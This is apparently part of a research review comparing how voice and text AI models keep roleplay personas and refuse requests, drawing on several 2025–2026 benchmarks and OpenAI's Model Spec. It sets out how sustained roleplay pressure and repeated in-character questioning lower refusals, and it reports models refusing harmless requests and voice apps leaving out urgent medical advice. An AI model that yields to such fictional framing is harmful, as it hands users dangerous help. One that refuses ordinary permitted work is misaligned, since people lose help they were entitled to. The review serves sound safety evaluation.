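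- **Each turn is independent.** In practice, one strange reply may lead to another, or may make the next one easier to get right.
- **All roles are equally hard.** A mixture of very fragile and very sturdy characters could produce the same average.
- **All conversations have 21.57 turns.** Their lengths vary, and one of the paper's examples has 35 turns.

The persona score is a check on the calculation. The best system missed 19.7 per cent of its persona criteria. If every turn had one such criterion and failures were independent, the first failure would come at about turn 5, but it came at about turn 10. One reason must be that many turns don't test the persona, since there are fewer than two criteria per turn on average and they cover three subjects. Many of the failures may also occur in a few bad conversations. RoleBreak's published averages don't show how much each explanation contributes.

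A first failure can also be minor. Calling the parrot by the wrong name ends the count, as does announcing "I am an AI language model", even if the captain recovers on the next turn. A single failure recorded by mistake also ends a run, so the measure is sensitive to errors by the judge. RoleBreak is designed to break characters, and a child who mostly wants to hear about the dragon will probably put less pressure on Fennel, the badger storyteller, than the benchmark would.

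### How a requested way of speaking fades

Lin and colleagues tested whether a voice starts well and then gets worse, which RoleBreak does not show. They used five speech-to-speech models, including GPT-4o and a 2025 version of Gemini Live. At the start of each four-turn conversation, a simulated user asked the model to keep to one speaking style throughout. The ten styles covered emotion, accent, volume and speed, and each model had 100 conversations per style.

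No model consistently kept the speaking style it was asked to use. When the models were asked to sound sad, GPT-4o's success rate over the three turns after the first averaged 26.7 percentage points lower than on the first turn. The drop was 21.3 points for Gemini Live and 65.3 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. A character meant to be grieving might well sound cheerful again by its third turn.

The models could still name the requested style even when they didn't speak in it. When Lin and colleagues asked what style the user had requested, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Live answered correctly at least 93 per cent of the time. In Step-Audio 2 mini, an open model, the researchers could measure attention, the weight the model places on each part of the conversation as it generates a reply. When the user had asked for fast or slow speech, the instruction received more than 8 per cent of the attention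 in the first reply and less than 0.6 per cent in the fourth.

The models maintained happy and neutral tones and a North American accent best. These were also the defaults for most of the models, so a model that loses its requested style will often go back to sounding like an ordinary assistant.

When the models restated the style before each reply, GPT-4o mini's drop for sadness shrank from 65.3 points to 30.3, and GPT-4o's from 26.7 to 14.9. A cascaded system that passed the style to its synthesiser at every turn lost no more than 3 points on any emotion. ActorMind, a system from Chen and colleagues, works out an emotion before speaking each line, so it should have a similar advantage, though its published test did not follow a character over a long conversation.

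Most of the models followed a style worse when the developer set it in the system prompt than when the user asked for it. For sadness, the first-turn success rate was about 30 points lower with the system prompt for GPT-4o and about 50 points lower for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, but this ranking doesn't guarantee that the developer's instructions will have much effect on the voice. All five models are older than GPT-Live, so a developer would have to repeat the test to find out whether the problem remains.

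### When the other speaker can react

RoleBreak's users speak lines written in advance, whereas real users react to what the character says, change the subject and sometimes try to trick it. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead had pairs of full-duplex models talk to each other for a minute at a time. Each model received a role, such as doctor or patient, and a language model later scored the transcript from 0 to 1 for how well each had kept to its role. The models were PersonaPlex, Raon-SpeechChat and MiniCPM-o 4.5, which also has a full-duplex mode.

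When the partner played along, Raon averaged 0.68, MiniCPM-o 0.62 and PersonaPlex 0.51. When Kim and colleagues told the partner to keep going off topic, PersonaPlex fell to 0.29, MiniCPM-o barely changed and Raon rose to 0.83. The digressions seem to have reinforced Raon's role.

Raon got into role within about 11 seconds, while PersonaPlex took 25 to 27 seconds with other models as partners, mostly because it began with small talk. In more than half of its conversations with a copy of itself, PersonaPlex never got into role. Once in role, it rarely left, whereas Raon drifted out again in more than half of its conversations with its own copy. A low persona score can therefore mean that the character faded after a good start or that it never properly appeared. A user would notice the difference, and only the second is a setup problem.

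How well a model kept a secret depended much more on its partner. In another task, one model had to protect a piece of information, such as which cottage a guest was staying in, while the other tried to get it to reveal the answer. Raon gave up the secret in 39 per cent of conversations with a copy of itself and in 63 per cent with PersonaPlex. Testing with a single questioner could therefore give a misleading result for a game in which the captain must not reveal where the treasure is.

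### Comparison with typed characters

The longest record of a model losing its character comes from text conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven text models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds per conversation. The user asked the character about itself in half of the conversations and in the rest asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

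The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points from beginning to end and asked the same test questions at each one, so they could compare early and late behaviour without generating a new conversation for every question. An automatic judge also scored each reply for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. One of the researchers checked 250 ratings across the study's tests and substantially agreed with the judge.

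All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell faster when the user asked for ordinary help. The characters' measured personality traits moved towards those of the same model with no character, rather than becoming random. By the last round, the characters had 41 per cent fewer of the word patterns that set them apart from a plain assistant. Larger models lost less, but even the largest lost some. If speech works the same way, a voice model playing a ship's captain will hold the character better when the user keeps asking about the ship than when the user asks for help with homework.

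None of the conversations came close to filling the models' context windows, the maximum length of text they can take in. The fading is therefore separate from the loss of detail that may occur when GPT-Live's servers compact a long conversation, and a long spoken adventure could have both problems.

A gradual decline over 100 typed rounds is hard to compare with a first failure at turn 10 in speech because the two measures are very different. Luz de Araujo and colleagues averaged ratings over ordinary questions, while RoleBreak counts turns until the first mistake under pressure. A character could average four out of five for an hour and still have made its first mistake within minutes.

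RoleBreak's cascaded systems allow a rougher comparison, since a text model writes all their replies. The cascade with a 9-billion-parameter text model scored 73.2 on persona, higher than all the models that work directly from sound, including the much larger Qwen3-Omni-30B. However, the cascade's text model is from a newer generation, which alone could explain the lead. Jiang and colleagues likewise concluded from SpeechRole that fidelity to a role still depends strongly on the underlying language model.

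Neither *Persistent Personas?* nor RoleBreak is a matched comparison of the same model in text and speech. Such a comparison would give the model the same roles and user lines, once typed and once spoken, and score the replies by the same criteria.

*Back in Style* (2026) compared how well simulated users kept to prescribed habits of expression, such as hedging often, in text and in voice. They kept to the six habits that can occur in both about as well in voice as in text. Text appeared to be ahead only because of two habits that exist solely in writing, capital letters and chat abbreviations. This suggests that a character's style need not weaken when it is spoken, but simulated users are not story characters, and the comparison does not show how long the habits last.

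Kim and colleagues found a large gap between speech and text models on a different skill, pooling information. They gave each of two partners part of the information needed to choose among five options, such as rehearsal rooms. Pairs of speech models shared 39 per cent of what they knew, and even the best pair, two copies of Raon, found the right answer only 35 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B, the text model on which both Raon and MiniCPM-o are based, shared 74 per cent in typed conversation and found the answer 55 per cent of the time. With a second minute of talking, the speech models shared more but did not find the right answer more often, so lack of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Raon and MiniCPM-o have also had a good deal of training beyond Qwen3-8B's, and the comparison can't separate the effects of that training from those of speaking aloud.

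## Whether the same request is refused in speech and in text

The simplest way to compare refusals in speech and text is to make the same request in both, without a persona or story. For example, a user could type a request for bomb-making instructions, then say the same words aloud. People disagree about which version a model is more likely to refuse. Some ChatGPT users complain that its voice mode turns down harmless questions, while safety researchers often describe speech as a weak point, where models answer requests they would refuse in writing.

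### Why the answers could differ

Many voice models that work directly from sound are built from text models that have already learned to refuse harmful requests. The developer attaches a component that converts sound into signals the text model can process, then trains the two to work together. Most of the resulting model's refusal training has therefore used typed requests.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for what spoken refusals depend on in five audio language models. They removed an internal pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing it from the middle and later layers of the text model greatly weakened the models' leaning towards refusal, while removing the corresponding pattern where sound enters the model had little effect. The weaker leaning did not always change the reply, so this is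 only part of the explanation. But it suggests that a voice model's refusals come largely from the text model inside it.

That caution helps only if a spoken request puts the model into much the same internal state as a typed one. Researchers call this match speech-text alignment, which is separate from aligning a model with human values. If the match is poor, the model may answer a spoken request that it would have refused if typed.

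A cascaded system avoids this problem because its language model always receives text, but it depends on an accurate transcript. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automatic safety judges for spoken conversations, two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper made noticeably more errors on turns about self-harm than on most other unsafe turns. If the recogniser mistranscribes the only word that signals danger, the language model receives a transcript with no sign of it. The study did not measure how transcription errors affect refusals.

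The brevity of spoken replies could make them safer or less safe than written ones, because a short reply has less room for dangerous detail and for warnings.

Finally, a company can give its voice app a different model, system prompt or set of filters from its text app. OpenAI trained GPT-Live to respond safely with the same infrastructure as its flagship models, and designed the safeguards around it to be on a par with those for text. These were the company's aims, and only a test with matched requests can show whether the two products refuse the same things.

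### VoxSafeBench's matched requests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, ran such a test on models, though not on finished apps. Their benchmark has 22 tasks in English and Chinese, covering safety, fairness and privacy. In some tasks the words are harmless and the risk is in the sound, such as a child's voice. In the others the risk is in the words, and every item comes in three versions:

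- **Text:** the model receives the request in writing.
- **Clean audio:** a neutral voice reads the same words.
- **Varied audio:** the speaker's accent, age, gender and emotion vary, and 30 per cent of the clips have public noise or classical music behind them.

A speech synthesiser produced most of the recordings. The team discarded any synthetic clip in which Whisper got more than 5 per cent of the words wrong, so unclear recordings should explain few of the failures.

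The researchers tested eight model variants. The five open ones are Kimi-Audio, Mimo-Audio, Qwen3-Omni, and versions of the last two that reason before answering. The three closed ones are GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the replies, counting as refusals those that declined or redirected the request without giving harmful details.

The task with plainly harmful requests has 8,708 items across the two languages, on subjects such as violence, cybercrime and dangerous medical advice. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

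| Model | English text | English clean audio | English varied audio | Chinese text | Chinese clean audio | Chinese varied audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
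| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | 97.3 | – | 97.2 | 94.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |

Each open model refused more than 91 per cent of the requests in every version. Their scores rose or fell by at most 1.6 percentage points from text to clean audio, and varied audio made little further difference. GPT-4o-Audio's scores were similarly high, but it was not tested with text, so the table can't show whether speech made it more or less likely to refuse.

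Gemini-3-Pro is the exception, refusing 82.5 per cent of the requests in English text and 92.1 per cent in clean English audio. Its English text score is unusually low, as its other five scores all lie between 90.5 and 93.5 per cent, so the gap is not good evidence that speech makes a model stricter. Gemini-3-Flash was also a little stricter in spoken English, but in Chinese it refused less in speech than in text, especially with varied audio.

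These requests are blunt, and most scores are so close to 100 that a small difference between speech and text would be hard to detect. Sustained roleplay lowers refusals steeply in both speech and text. People checked DeepSeek-V3's judgements only on the tasks where the risk comes from the sound, not on these refusals.

The team separately asked the models whether the same content was unsafe. Mimo-Audio called only 12.3 per cent of the English text items unsafe, although it refused 93.3 per cent of them. Kimi-Audio recognised 77.4 per cent of the English items as unsafe in text but only 58.5 per cent in clean audio, while its refusal rate barely changed. A model's ability to label a spoken request as dangerous therefore poorly predicts whether it will refuse.

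### Card numbers and confidences

VoxSafeBench found a much larger difference when the request concerned private information. One task asks the model to repeat, format, check or save details such as a card number, password or government ID. Across both languages, Gemini-3-Pro refused 75.9 per cent of these requests in text but only 21.1 per cent in clean audio. Gemini-3-Flash refused 31.5 per cent in text and 1.8 per cent in clean audio. The five open variants refused between 2 and 6 percentage points more in speech than in text.

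It is debatable whether a model should refuse to read back a user's own card number, but that doesn't explain why the answer should depend on whether the user speaks or types. Gemini-3-Pro's refusal rate also fell, though by less, for requests to pass on or polish something told in confidence, such as someone's health problem. It refused 91.5 per cent of these requests in text and 61.7 per cent in clean audio.

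The same model was stricter in speech than in text about plainly harmful requests, but far laxer about secrets. A general shift in caution can't explain both results. The researchers conclude that safeguards for credentials don't transfer reliably from text to speech, but they can't tell what in Google's training caused the difference.

### How refusals spread from text to speech during training

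Enough training on speech may explain the small gaps for plainly harmful requests. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attached a speech component to four small text models and trained them on 1,604 hours of synthetic spoken instructions. They trained each model in two ways, either adjusting all its parameters or using LoRA, which takes less compute and adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

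At several points during training, the researchers gave the models requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, in both speech and text. The table shows how many percentage points higher the refusal score was in text than in speech.

| Text model | All parameters, 2,000 steps | All parameters, 10,000 steps | LoRA, 2,000 steps | LoRA, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.2 | 0.6 | 55.9 | 3.7 |
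| Llama3.2-3B | 22.9 | 0.6 | 86.4 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 | 1.2 | 31.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The gap was smaller at the end in all eight cases, though it did not shrink steadily in every one. The most extreme case was Llama3.2-3B with LoRA. After 2,000 steps, it refused 97.5 per cent of the typed requests and 11.2 per cent of the spoken ones. By the end, it refused 79.7 per cent of the spoken requests, well below its refusal rate for typed ones.

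The early figures probably overstate the danger. A model that has barely learned to process speech may give an irrelevant answer to a request for help building a bomb, and that answer counts as a failure to refuse even though it doesn't help.

Refusal also transferred from text to speech more completely than knowledge did. At the end of LoRA training, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal scores for speech and text were about 2 points apart, but it scored 56.3 per cent in speech and 87.7 per cent in text on a set of science questions. This is probably because the model can refuse a blunt request once it understands the general meaning, whereas the answer to a science question may depend on a single word. Xiang and colleagues had also filtered their training conversations for safety, so the models probably had few spoken refusals to copy and learned to refuse speech mainly through its growing similarity to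 text.

The team also tested four publicly released models. Three refused slightly less often in speech than in text, by 1.2 to 5.6 percentage points. The fourth, BLSP, refused fewer than 9 per cent of the requests in either form. A small gap does not mean a speech model is safe if the text model it is built on rarely refuses.

### Evidence that speech is laxer

Two other studies found speech clearly less safe than text. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal 1,400 unsafe requests in a single synthetic voice. They scored only replies that showed the model had understood the request. On their measure, safety was worse in audio than in text by a relative 31 per cent for Qwen2-Audio and 22 per cent for Phi-4.

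In Aloufi and colleagues' test, Qwen2-Audio explicitly refused 46.2 per cent of the spoken requests. In Xiang and colleagues' test it refused 97.7 per cent, 1.2 points below its score in text. Part of the difference comes from how the studies define refusal. Aloufi and colleagues separately counted harmless answers that were not explicit refusals, which made up another 41.9 per cent of Qwen2-Audio's replies. Only 11.4 per cent were risky or harmful. Some of the harmless answers would probably count as refusals under a definition that includes safe redirection.

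The requests also differ. Aloufi and colleagues included controversial topics and misinformation, to which a model can often respond harmlessly without refusing. Speech may affect these borderline requests more than a direct request for a weapon.

*RedVox* (2026) tested safety and fairness in several languages. When requests were spoken, 10 to 44 per cent of replies were unsafe or controversial, depending on the model. In open models, the share was generally lowest for text alone, higher for text accompanied by a sound, and highest for speech. The spoken requests may have been worded differently from the typed ones, so the increase from text with a sound to speech is weak evidence about the effect of speech itself.

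The middle step is more informative because the written request stayed the same and the researchers added only silence or noise. Some open models still gave more unsafe or controversial replies, and for one of them, Voxtral, the increase reached 20 per cent. Audio without any words can apparently make a model less cautious. This result is hard to reconcile with the small gaps in VoxSafeBench, although the two studies used different models and RedVox's count includes replies about stereotypes, which were often controversial without being plainly dangerous.

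### Advice to an injured user

Some requests need a safe answer but not a refusal. For example, if a user says they fell down the stairs during a fight and hit their head, the model should help, including by telling them to get medical attention.

Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with one account of about 120 words (*Not the Same Protector*, 2026). The speaker has confronted someone for using a personal item without permission, the argument has turned physical, and the speaker is hurt. The account includes swearing and crying but does not say how serious the injury is. Under British clinical guidance, people giving non-medical advice should encourage anyone with concerns after a head injury to seek medical advice immediately, however mild the injury.

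The researchers gave this account to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok in three ways: typed into each company's app, spoken to the app's voice interface, and sent as a recording through the API, the connection that outside developers use. They collected 30 replies from each model in each condition. Two of the researchers then coded whether each reply directed the user to medical care.

Every model gave that advice in all 30 typed conversations and all 30 API replies. In the voice interface, none of them did.

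| Model | Advised medical care by voice | 95% interval for voice | Median words, text app | Median words, voice app | Median words, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 25 of 30 | 66–93% | 217 | 76 | 276 |
| Gemini | 25 of 30 | 66–93% | 404 | 44 | 45 |
| GPT | 21 of 30 | 52–83% | 118 | 113 | 84 |
| Grok | 10 of 30 | 19–51% | 388 | 42 | 106 |

A perfect score in 30 replies has an interval of 89 to 100 per cent. GPT and Grok fell well below that range in voice. The falls for Claude and Gemini are less certain because their intervals overlap with it slightly. If the interface made no difference, five omissions among 60 replies would all occur in voice by chance about 2.6 per cent of the time. That would be a notable coincidence in one model, and it happened in both Claude and Gemini, alongside larger falls in GPT and Grok.

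Lee and colleagues argue that reply length can't fully explain why advice was missing from voice replies. Length may have played a part, since Claude, Gemini and Grok gave much shorter replies in the voice app than in the text app. But Gemini's API replies were as short as its voice replies and always included the advice, which needs only a few words. GPT's typical voice reply was about as long as its typed reply, yet nine of its 30 voice replies left the advice out.

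The argument from GPT is weaker than it looks, because the similar overall medians don't reflect a group of very short voice replies that lacked the advice. GPT's voice replies ranged from 16 to 231 words, and those without the advice had a median of 26 words. For all four models, voice replies without the advice were shorter than those with it.

However, short replies may not have caused the omissions. In a spoken conversation, a model may ask a question first and leave its advice for the next turn, and this test stopped after one reply. GPT asked about the user's safety or injuries more often by voice (15 replies) than in text (4). But Gemini asked less often by voice (8 replies) than in text (28), so a more conversational style can't explain the fall in every model.

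The API results suggest that speech as an input was not the problem. Gemini, GPT and Grok received the actual recordings through the API and gave the advice every time. Something about the voice apps, such as their instructions or the model behind them, seems a better explanation. Even so, several differences between the conditions limit that comparison:

- **The models differed.** The API test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, while the app test used Gemini 3.5 Flash.
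- **Claude's API could not take audio.** It received a transcript and measurements of the voice, such as pitch and pauses.
- **GPT's app replies came from an unusual place.** The researchers used Work, a task-oriented ChatGPT interface, instead of the standard chat.
- **The speakers differed.** Ten people recorded the account for the voice apps, but the API test used only two recordings.

The comparison between text and voice apps avoids some of these problems, and the paper names the same model for both apps from each company. However, a voice app can still place another model between the user and the named one, as GPT-Live does.

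The coders may also have been lenient. In one published example from Claude's voice app, they counted a remark that the injuries sounded concerning as a direction to seek care, although their definition requires an explicit direction. Stricter coding might therefore show an even larger fall in such directions in voice.

The test used a single story in one language, so the exact rates are weak evidence about other emergencies. A user with chest pain, or one who describes the injury calmly, might get a different result. For a voice product, the important finding is that perfect scores in the text app did not predict the scores in the voice app.

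### Harmless requests that voice models refuse

A fair comparison also needs harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 audio models on sentences that sound harmful alone but become harmless when heard with the background sound. For example, the sounds of a basketball game make it clear that a cry of "shoot!" is harmless.

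The researchers generated background sounds for 50 scenes, including cooking, sport and emergency work, and paired each with ten spoken sentences. People who checked a sample judged 92.0 per cent of the sentences harmful on their own and 95.3 per cent harmless with the background. The models' refusal rates for the harmless combinations ranged from 17.8 per cent for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

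Yang and colleagues also combined two results into one score: the share of harmful sentences that a model refused without the background, and the share of harmless combinations that it answered. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is possible to work backwards. If *M* is the combined score and *A* is the share of harmless combinations answered, the share of harmful sentences refused is:

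*R* = *M* × *A* / (2*A* − *M*)

OpenAI's GPT-Audio scored 48.17 and answered 57.2 per cent of the harmless combinations. These figures give an *R* of 41.6 per cent, almost the same as the 42.8 per cent of harmless combinations that it refused. The background that should have cleared up the misunderstanding did not visibly help.

By the same calculation, Qwen2-Audio refused 83.4 per cent of requests without the background and 17.8 per cent with it. The model may have understood the scenes well, but RedVox's result with silence and noise suggests that the extra sound could have made it less likely to refuse whether or not the scene made the request harmless.

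When Yang and colleagues added a written description of the background, every model refused fewer of the harmless combinations. The models evidently used the context better in writing than in sound. Refusing these harmless combinations is a form of excessive caution in voice models, but the test had no text-only version, so it doesn't show that they refuse ordinary harmless questions more often in speech than in text.

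When a developer's system prompt stressed safety, the refusal rate for harmless requests also generally rose, in some cases to as much as 100 per cent. A company could therefore make its voice app stricter than its text app by giving it more cautious instructions, without changing the model.

Evidence from voice products is mostly anecdotal. In *Frustration with Over-Censorship in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes refusals during conversations about Roman emperors, science and the design of AI systems. The user says that, when challenged, the model would agree to continue and then refuse again a minute or two later. Another user reports that the mode mistook ordinary German words for forbidden ones and would not translate them. These refusals seem more likely to result from a faulty filter or misheard speech than from a rule against the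 topics discussed.

Annoyed users are more likely to post than satisfied ones, and nobody in the thread ran a controlled test of the same questions in text. The complaints also concern an older product, because OpenAI has used GPT-Live for ChatGPT Voice since July 2026. They justify testing GPT-Live with harmless requests, but they don't show how it behaves.

### Whether voice is stricter or laxer

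A well-trained voice model usually refuses blunt harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, so a developer can learn a good deal by testing those requests in writing. Neither the belief that voice is laxer nor the belief that it is stricter holds as a general rule. The first still holds for models with less speech training, for some private information, and for advice that a voice app may leave out. The evidence for the second comes from Gemini-3-Pro in English and from users' complaints about an older ChatGPT voice mode, which is too little to extend to voice models in general.

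## What a fictional frame changes about refusals

Fiction often needs villains, violence and grief. A voice model tells stories poorly if it refuses such material or interrupts a pirate story to remind the listener that piracy is wrong. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should go along with a user's request for roleplay or creative help without imposing an objective point of view. For example, a model playing a captain who defends flogging doesn't have to give the case against it.

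A recipe for an explosive that appears in a story also works outside it. The useful distinction is between depicting a harm and giving usable help with it. A depiction shows what happened, who did it and what followed. Usable help is anything a person could use to do harm outside the story, such as quantities, a working method or a finished threat to send to someone. One way to tell them apart is to remove the characters and setting and check whether any usable help remains.

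### Three spoken examples

Suppose a user asks a voice model to play an inspector and explain how Lady Harcourt died. The inspector can reveal that someone poisoned her tea, that she complained of the taste, and that only her nephew had been in the pantry. Those clues are enough to solve the crime. The dose and the source of the poison would add almost nothing to the puzzle, but a real poisoner would need them.

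In the second example, the pirate captain drops his voice and promises to feed the deckhand to the sharks. The threat contains no information that anyone could misuse, and frightening the deckhand is the purpose of the scene. If the user wanted to send a former partner a recording of the captain threatening them by name, the wording might hardly change, but the recording would be a real threat.

In the third example, the deckhand asks how to mix powder for the cannons and wants real quantities. The captain can describe the gunner's blackened hands, the fear of a stray spark and the roar when the gun goes off, but he can't give the quantities. Similarly, OpenAI lets its models give a general overview of an illegal drug, but not the amounts, temperatures or times needed to make it.

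Intent makes the third example harder. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the model should calculate it. In another, the user wants the volume to buy enough explosives to build the bomb, and the model should refuse. If the deckhand announces that he will blow up the governor's house, the intent belongs to a character, and the user may only want an exciting story.

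OpenAI tells its models never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so a model playing the captain has to judge from the context or give a reply that would be harmless whoever was asking. The second option is safer and takes little away from the story, since the governor's house can blow up without the model working out how much explosive it would take.

### What OpenAI's rules allow in fiction

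Under OpenAI's rules, the effect of a fictional frame depends on the kind of content, as the table shows. The ranks are the Model Spec's levels of authority, with root at the top.

| Content | Rank of the rule | What a fictional frame changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps for illegal or dangerous activities | Root | Nothing |
| Sexual content involving minors | Root | Nothing, as the ban includes fictional characters |
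| Hateful content about protected groups, or praise for violent extremism | Root | Unclear: the exceptions cover critical, factual and educational uses but do not name fiction |
| Erotica and extreme gore | System | There is an exception for artistic contexts |
| Insults and abuse | User | A user can ask for them explicitly, within the other rules |

The artistic exception evidently doesn't allow explicit sex just because it is in a story. In one example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and OpenAI wants the model to write a version that isn't explicit. OpenAI gives no matching example for gore, so it is hard to tell how bloody a sea battle can be.

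The rule on hateful and extremist content could also cause problems for serious fiction. A captain's call to mutiny praises violence for an invented cause, but a drama about a real extremist movement might need a recruiter whose speech is persuasive enough to explain why people joined. The drama may well criticize the movement, but the speech itself would still be extremist praise, which OpenAI's rules don't allow even with a disclaimer. The model would probably do better to describe the speech and its effect on the crowd than to perform it.

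The gore rule explicitly covers sound, including "erotic or violent visceral noises", so a voice model could break it without speaking a forbidden word. Many murder mysteries include a dying groan, while a long, realistic performance of a torture scene might count as extreme gore. Their transcripts could look almost the same, so a text-only filter would be a poor check.

Because the rule on erotica and gore is a system-level rule, OpenAI can vary it by product or by the user's age. In October 2025 it was exploring ways to allow more of both for adults. It can't relax the ban on detailed instructions in the same way, since that is a root-level rule. A developer therefore can't permit the captain in a pirate game to share a recipe by writing "this is all fiction" into the game's instructions.

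These details come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI revised in December 2025 and August 2026. The company's *Model Release Notes* summarise the changes, which include tighter limits on roleplay for teenagers and new guidance on false premises. The summaries mention no change to fiction for adults. Other companies set their own limits, so the same story may go further on one company's model than on another's.

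### Refusals under sustained pressure

A rule against giving instructions in a story works only if the model still follows it late in the story. A 2024 study found that fictional framing made ChatGPT's voice mode at the time much more likely to comply with unsafe requests. In VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues tested later models with single requests and with conversations of several turns that kept pressing for harmful content, using roleplay mixed with other tactics. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

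| Model | English text | English speech | Chinese text | Chinese speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 45.0 | 44.2 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| Mimo-Audio | 7.5 | 27.7 | 9.2 | 37.5 |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 11.0 | 15.0 | 7.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 12.5 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 12.5 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 9.2 | – | 13.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 12.5 | 24.2 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
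| Gemini-3-Pro | 10.8 | 10.0 | 15.8 | 10.0 |

In each language, six of the seven models tested in text refused less than 15 per cent of the time, although the same models had refused at least 82 per cent of plainly harmful typed requests. GPT-4o-Audio's refusal rate fell from 97.0 per cent for plain requests in clean English audio to 9.2 per cent under sustained pressure. A high refusal rate for single requests is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a long conversation with a determined user.

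Wang and colleagues conclude that safety fell further in text than in speech. They write that the models tended to give longer, more detailed unsafe replies in text and more often gave short refusals in speech. They attribute the difference to the models' stronger tendency to be helpful in text.

The scores only partly support this. The refusal rate was higher in speech in eight of the 14 comparisons, higher in text in five, and tied in one. On average, it was about 6 percentage points higher in speech in English and 5 points higher in Chinese, but much of that difference comes from the two versions of Mimo-Audio. Without them, the rate is about 3 points higher in speech in English and slightly higher in text in Chinese. The percentages are consistent with about 120 conversations per language. If that is the sample size, a single conversation would shift a score by almost a point, and some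 of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because the published results include no reply lengths. If short replies do protect spoken conversations, the protection is accidental, and a developer who asks for long, detailed storytelling could remove it. The models may also have followed a long spoken conversation less well than a typed one, so the pressure built up less effectively. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the same conversation in speech and in text while fixing the length of its replies.

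Wang and colleagues also report that models that reason before answering fell further than standard ones, probably because they followed a bad premise to its conclusion. In the multi-turn refusal rates, this pattern appears mainly in speech. The reasoning model refused less often than its standard counterpart in five of six spoken comparisons, but in only two of six typed ones. These counts follow the researchers in treating Gemini-3-Pro as the reasoning counterpart of Gemini-3-Flash.

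At least some models often seem to recognise harm but still don't refuse. In a related test that applied pressure in a single typed English message, Gemini-3-Flash identified 78.4 per cent of the messages as unsafe when asked, but refused only 17.4 per cent. Roleplay was again one of several tactics. Better detection alone would not have fixed most of the failures to refuse, because the model could already identify those messages as unsafe.

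Wang and colleagues did not score roleplay separately, so it is unknown how much of the fall comes from fiction. Persistence alone might have produced much of it. The missing experiment would test the same requests with and without a fictional frame, in one turn and in many, in both speech and text. RoleBreak's characters also broke safety rules in long conversations, but it has no matching conversations without a character, so it can't isolate the effect of fiction.

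VoxSafeBench's pressure tests also contain no legitimate stories, so a model that refused every villain and every death would score perfectly, even though it would be a poor storyteller. The test conversations were designed to obtain harmful content, which most players never ask for, so a refusal rate of 10 per cent doesn't mean that nine in ten pirate games end in dangerous advice.

### Declining in character or stepping out

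A model that refuses can do so as the captain or as itself. The captain's reply, "Powder's the gunner's business. Back to the wheel!", takes about three seconds to say and keeps the game going. Speaking as itself, the model might say, "I'm stepping out of the story for a moment. I can't give real quantities for explosives. Shall we go back to the ship?" This takes about ten seconds and breaks the mood. Both replies withhold the recipe, so the choice between them depends on what the listener understands and does next.

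Declining in character suits a listener who asked innocently. Someone absorbed in a sea battle may want to know about gunpowder without intending to make it, and a formal refusal can sound like an accusation. OpenAI wants its models to refuse without preaching and warns them against repeatedly reminding users that they are AI. It also prefers what it calls safe completion, in which the model briefly explains why it can't answer fully and then offers as much safe help as possible. A model playing the captain can do this by describing the gun deck.

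The captain has more trouble explaining his refusal. He says that powder is the gunner's business, which is a reason within the story, but the real reason is that the instructions could hurt someone. On a screen, an app could show a short note beside his line to explain this. A listener without a screen has only the line and may take it as a clue, because in an adventure game, hearing that the gunner knows something is a good reason to go and find the gunner.

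The deckhand may then ask the gunner, the ship's cook and a passing smuggler, all played by the same model. Each refusal in character encourages another attempt, and VoxSafeBench's results suggest that models are weak against repeated attempts. If the model says plainly that it won't give the quantities, whichever character the user asks, the refusal no longer looks like a puzzle to solve. This may also keep an innocent player from searching for an answer that the game will never provide.

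An invented answer would be worse than either kind of refusal. If the captain makes up a harmless-sounding recipe to keep the story moving, the listener can't tell it's invented, and someone might try it. The same goes for a ship's doctor who recommends a made-up dose of a real medicine.

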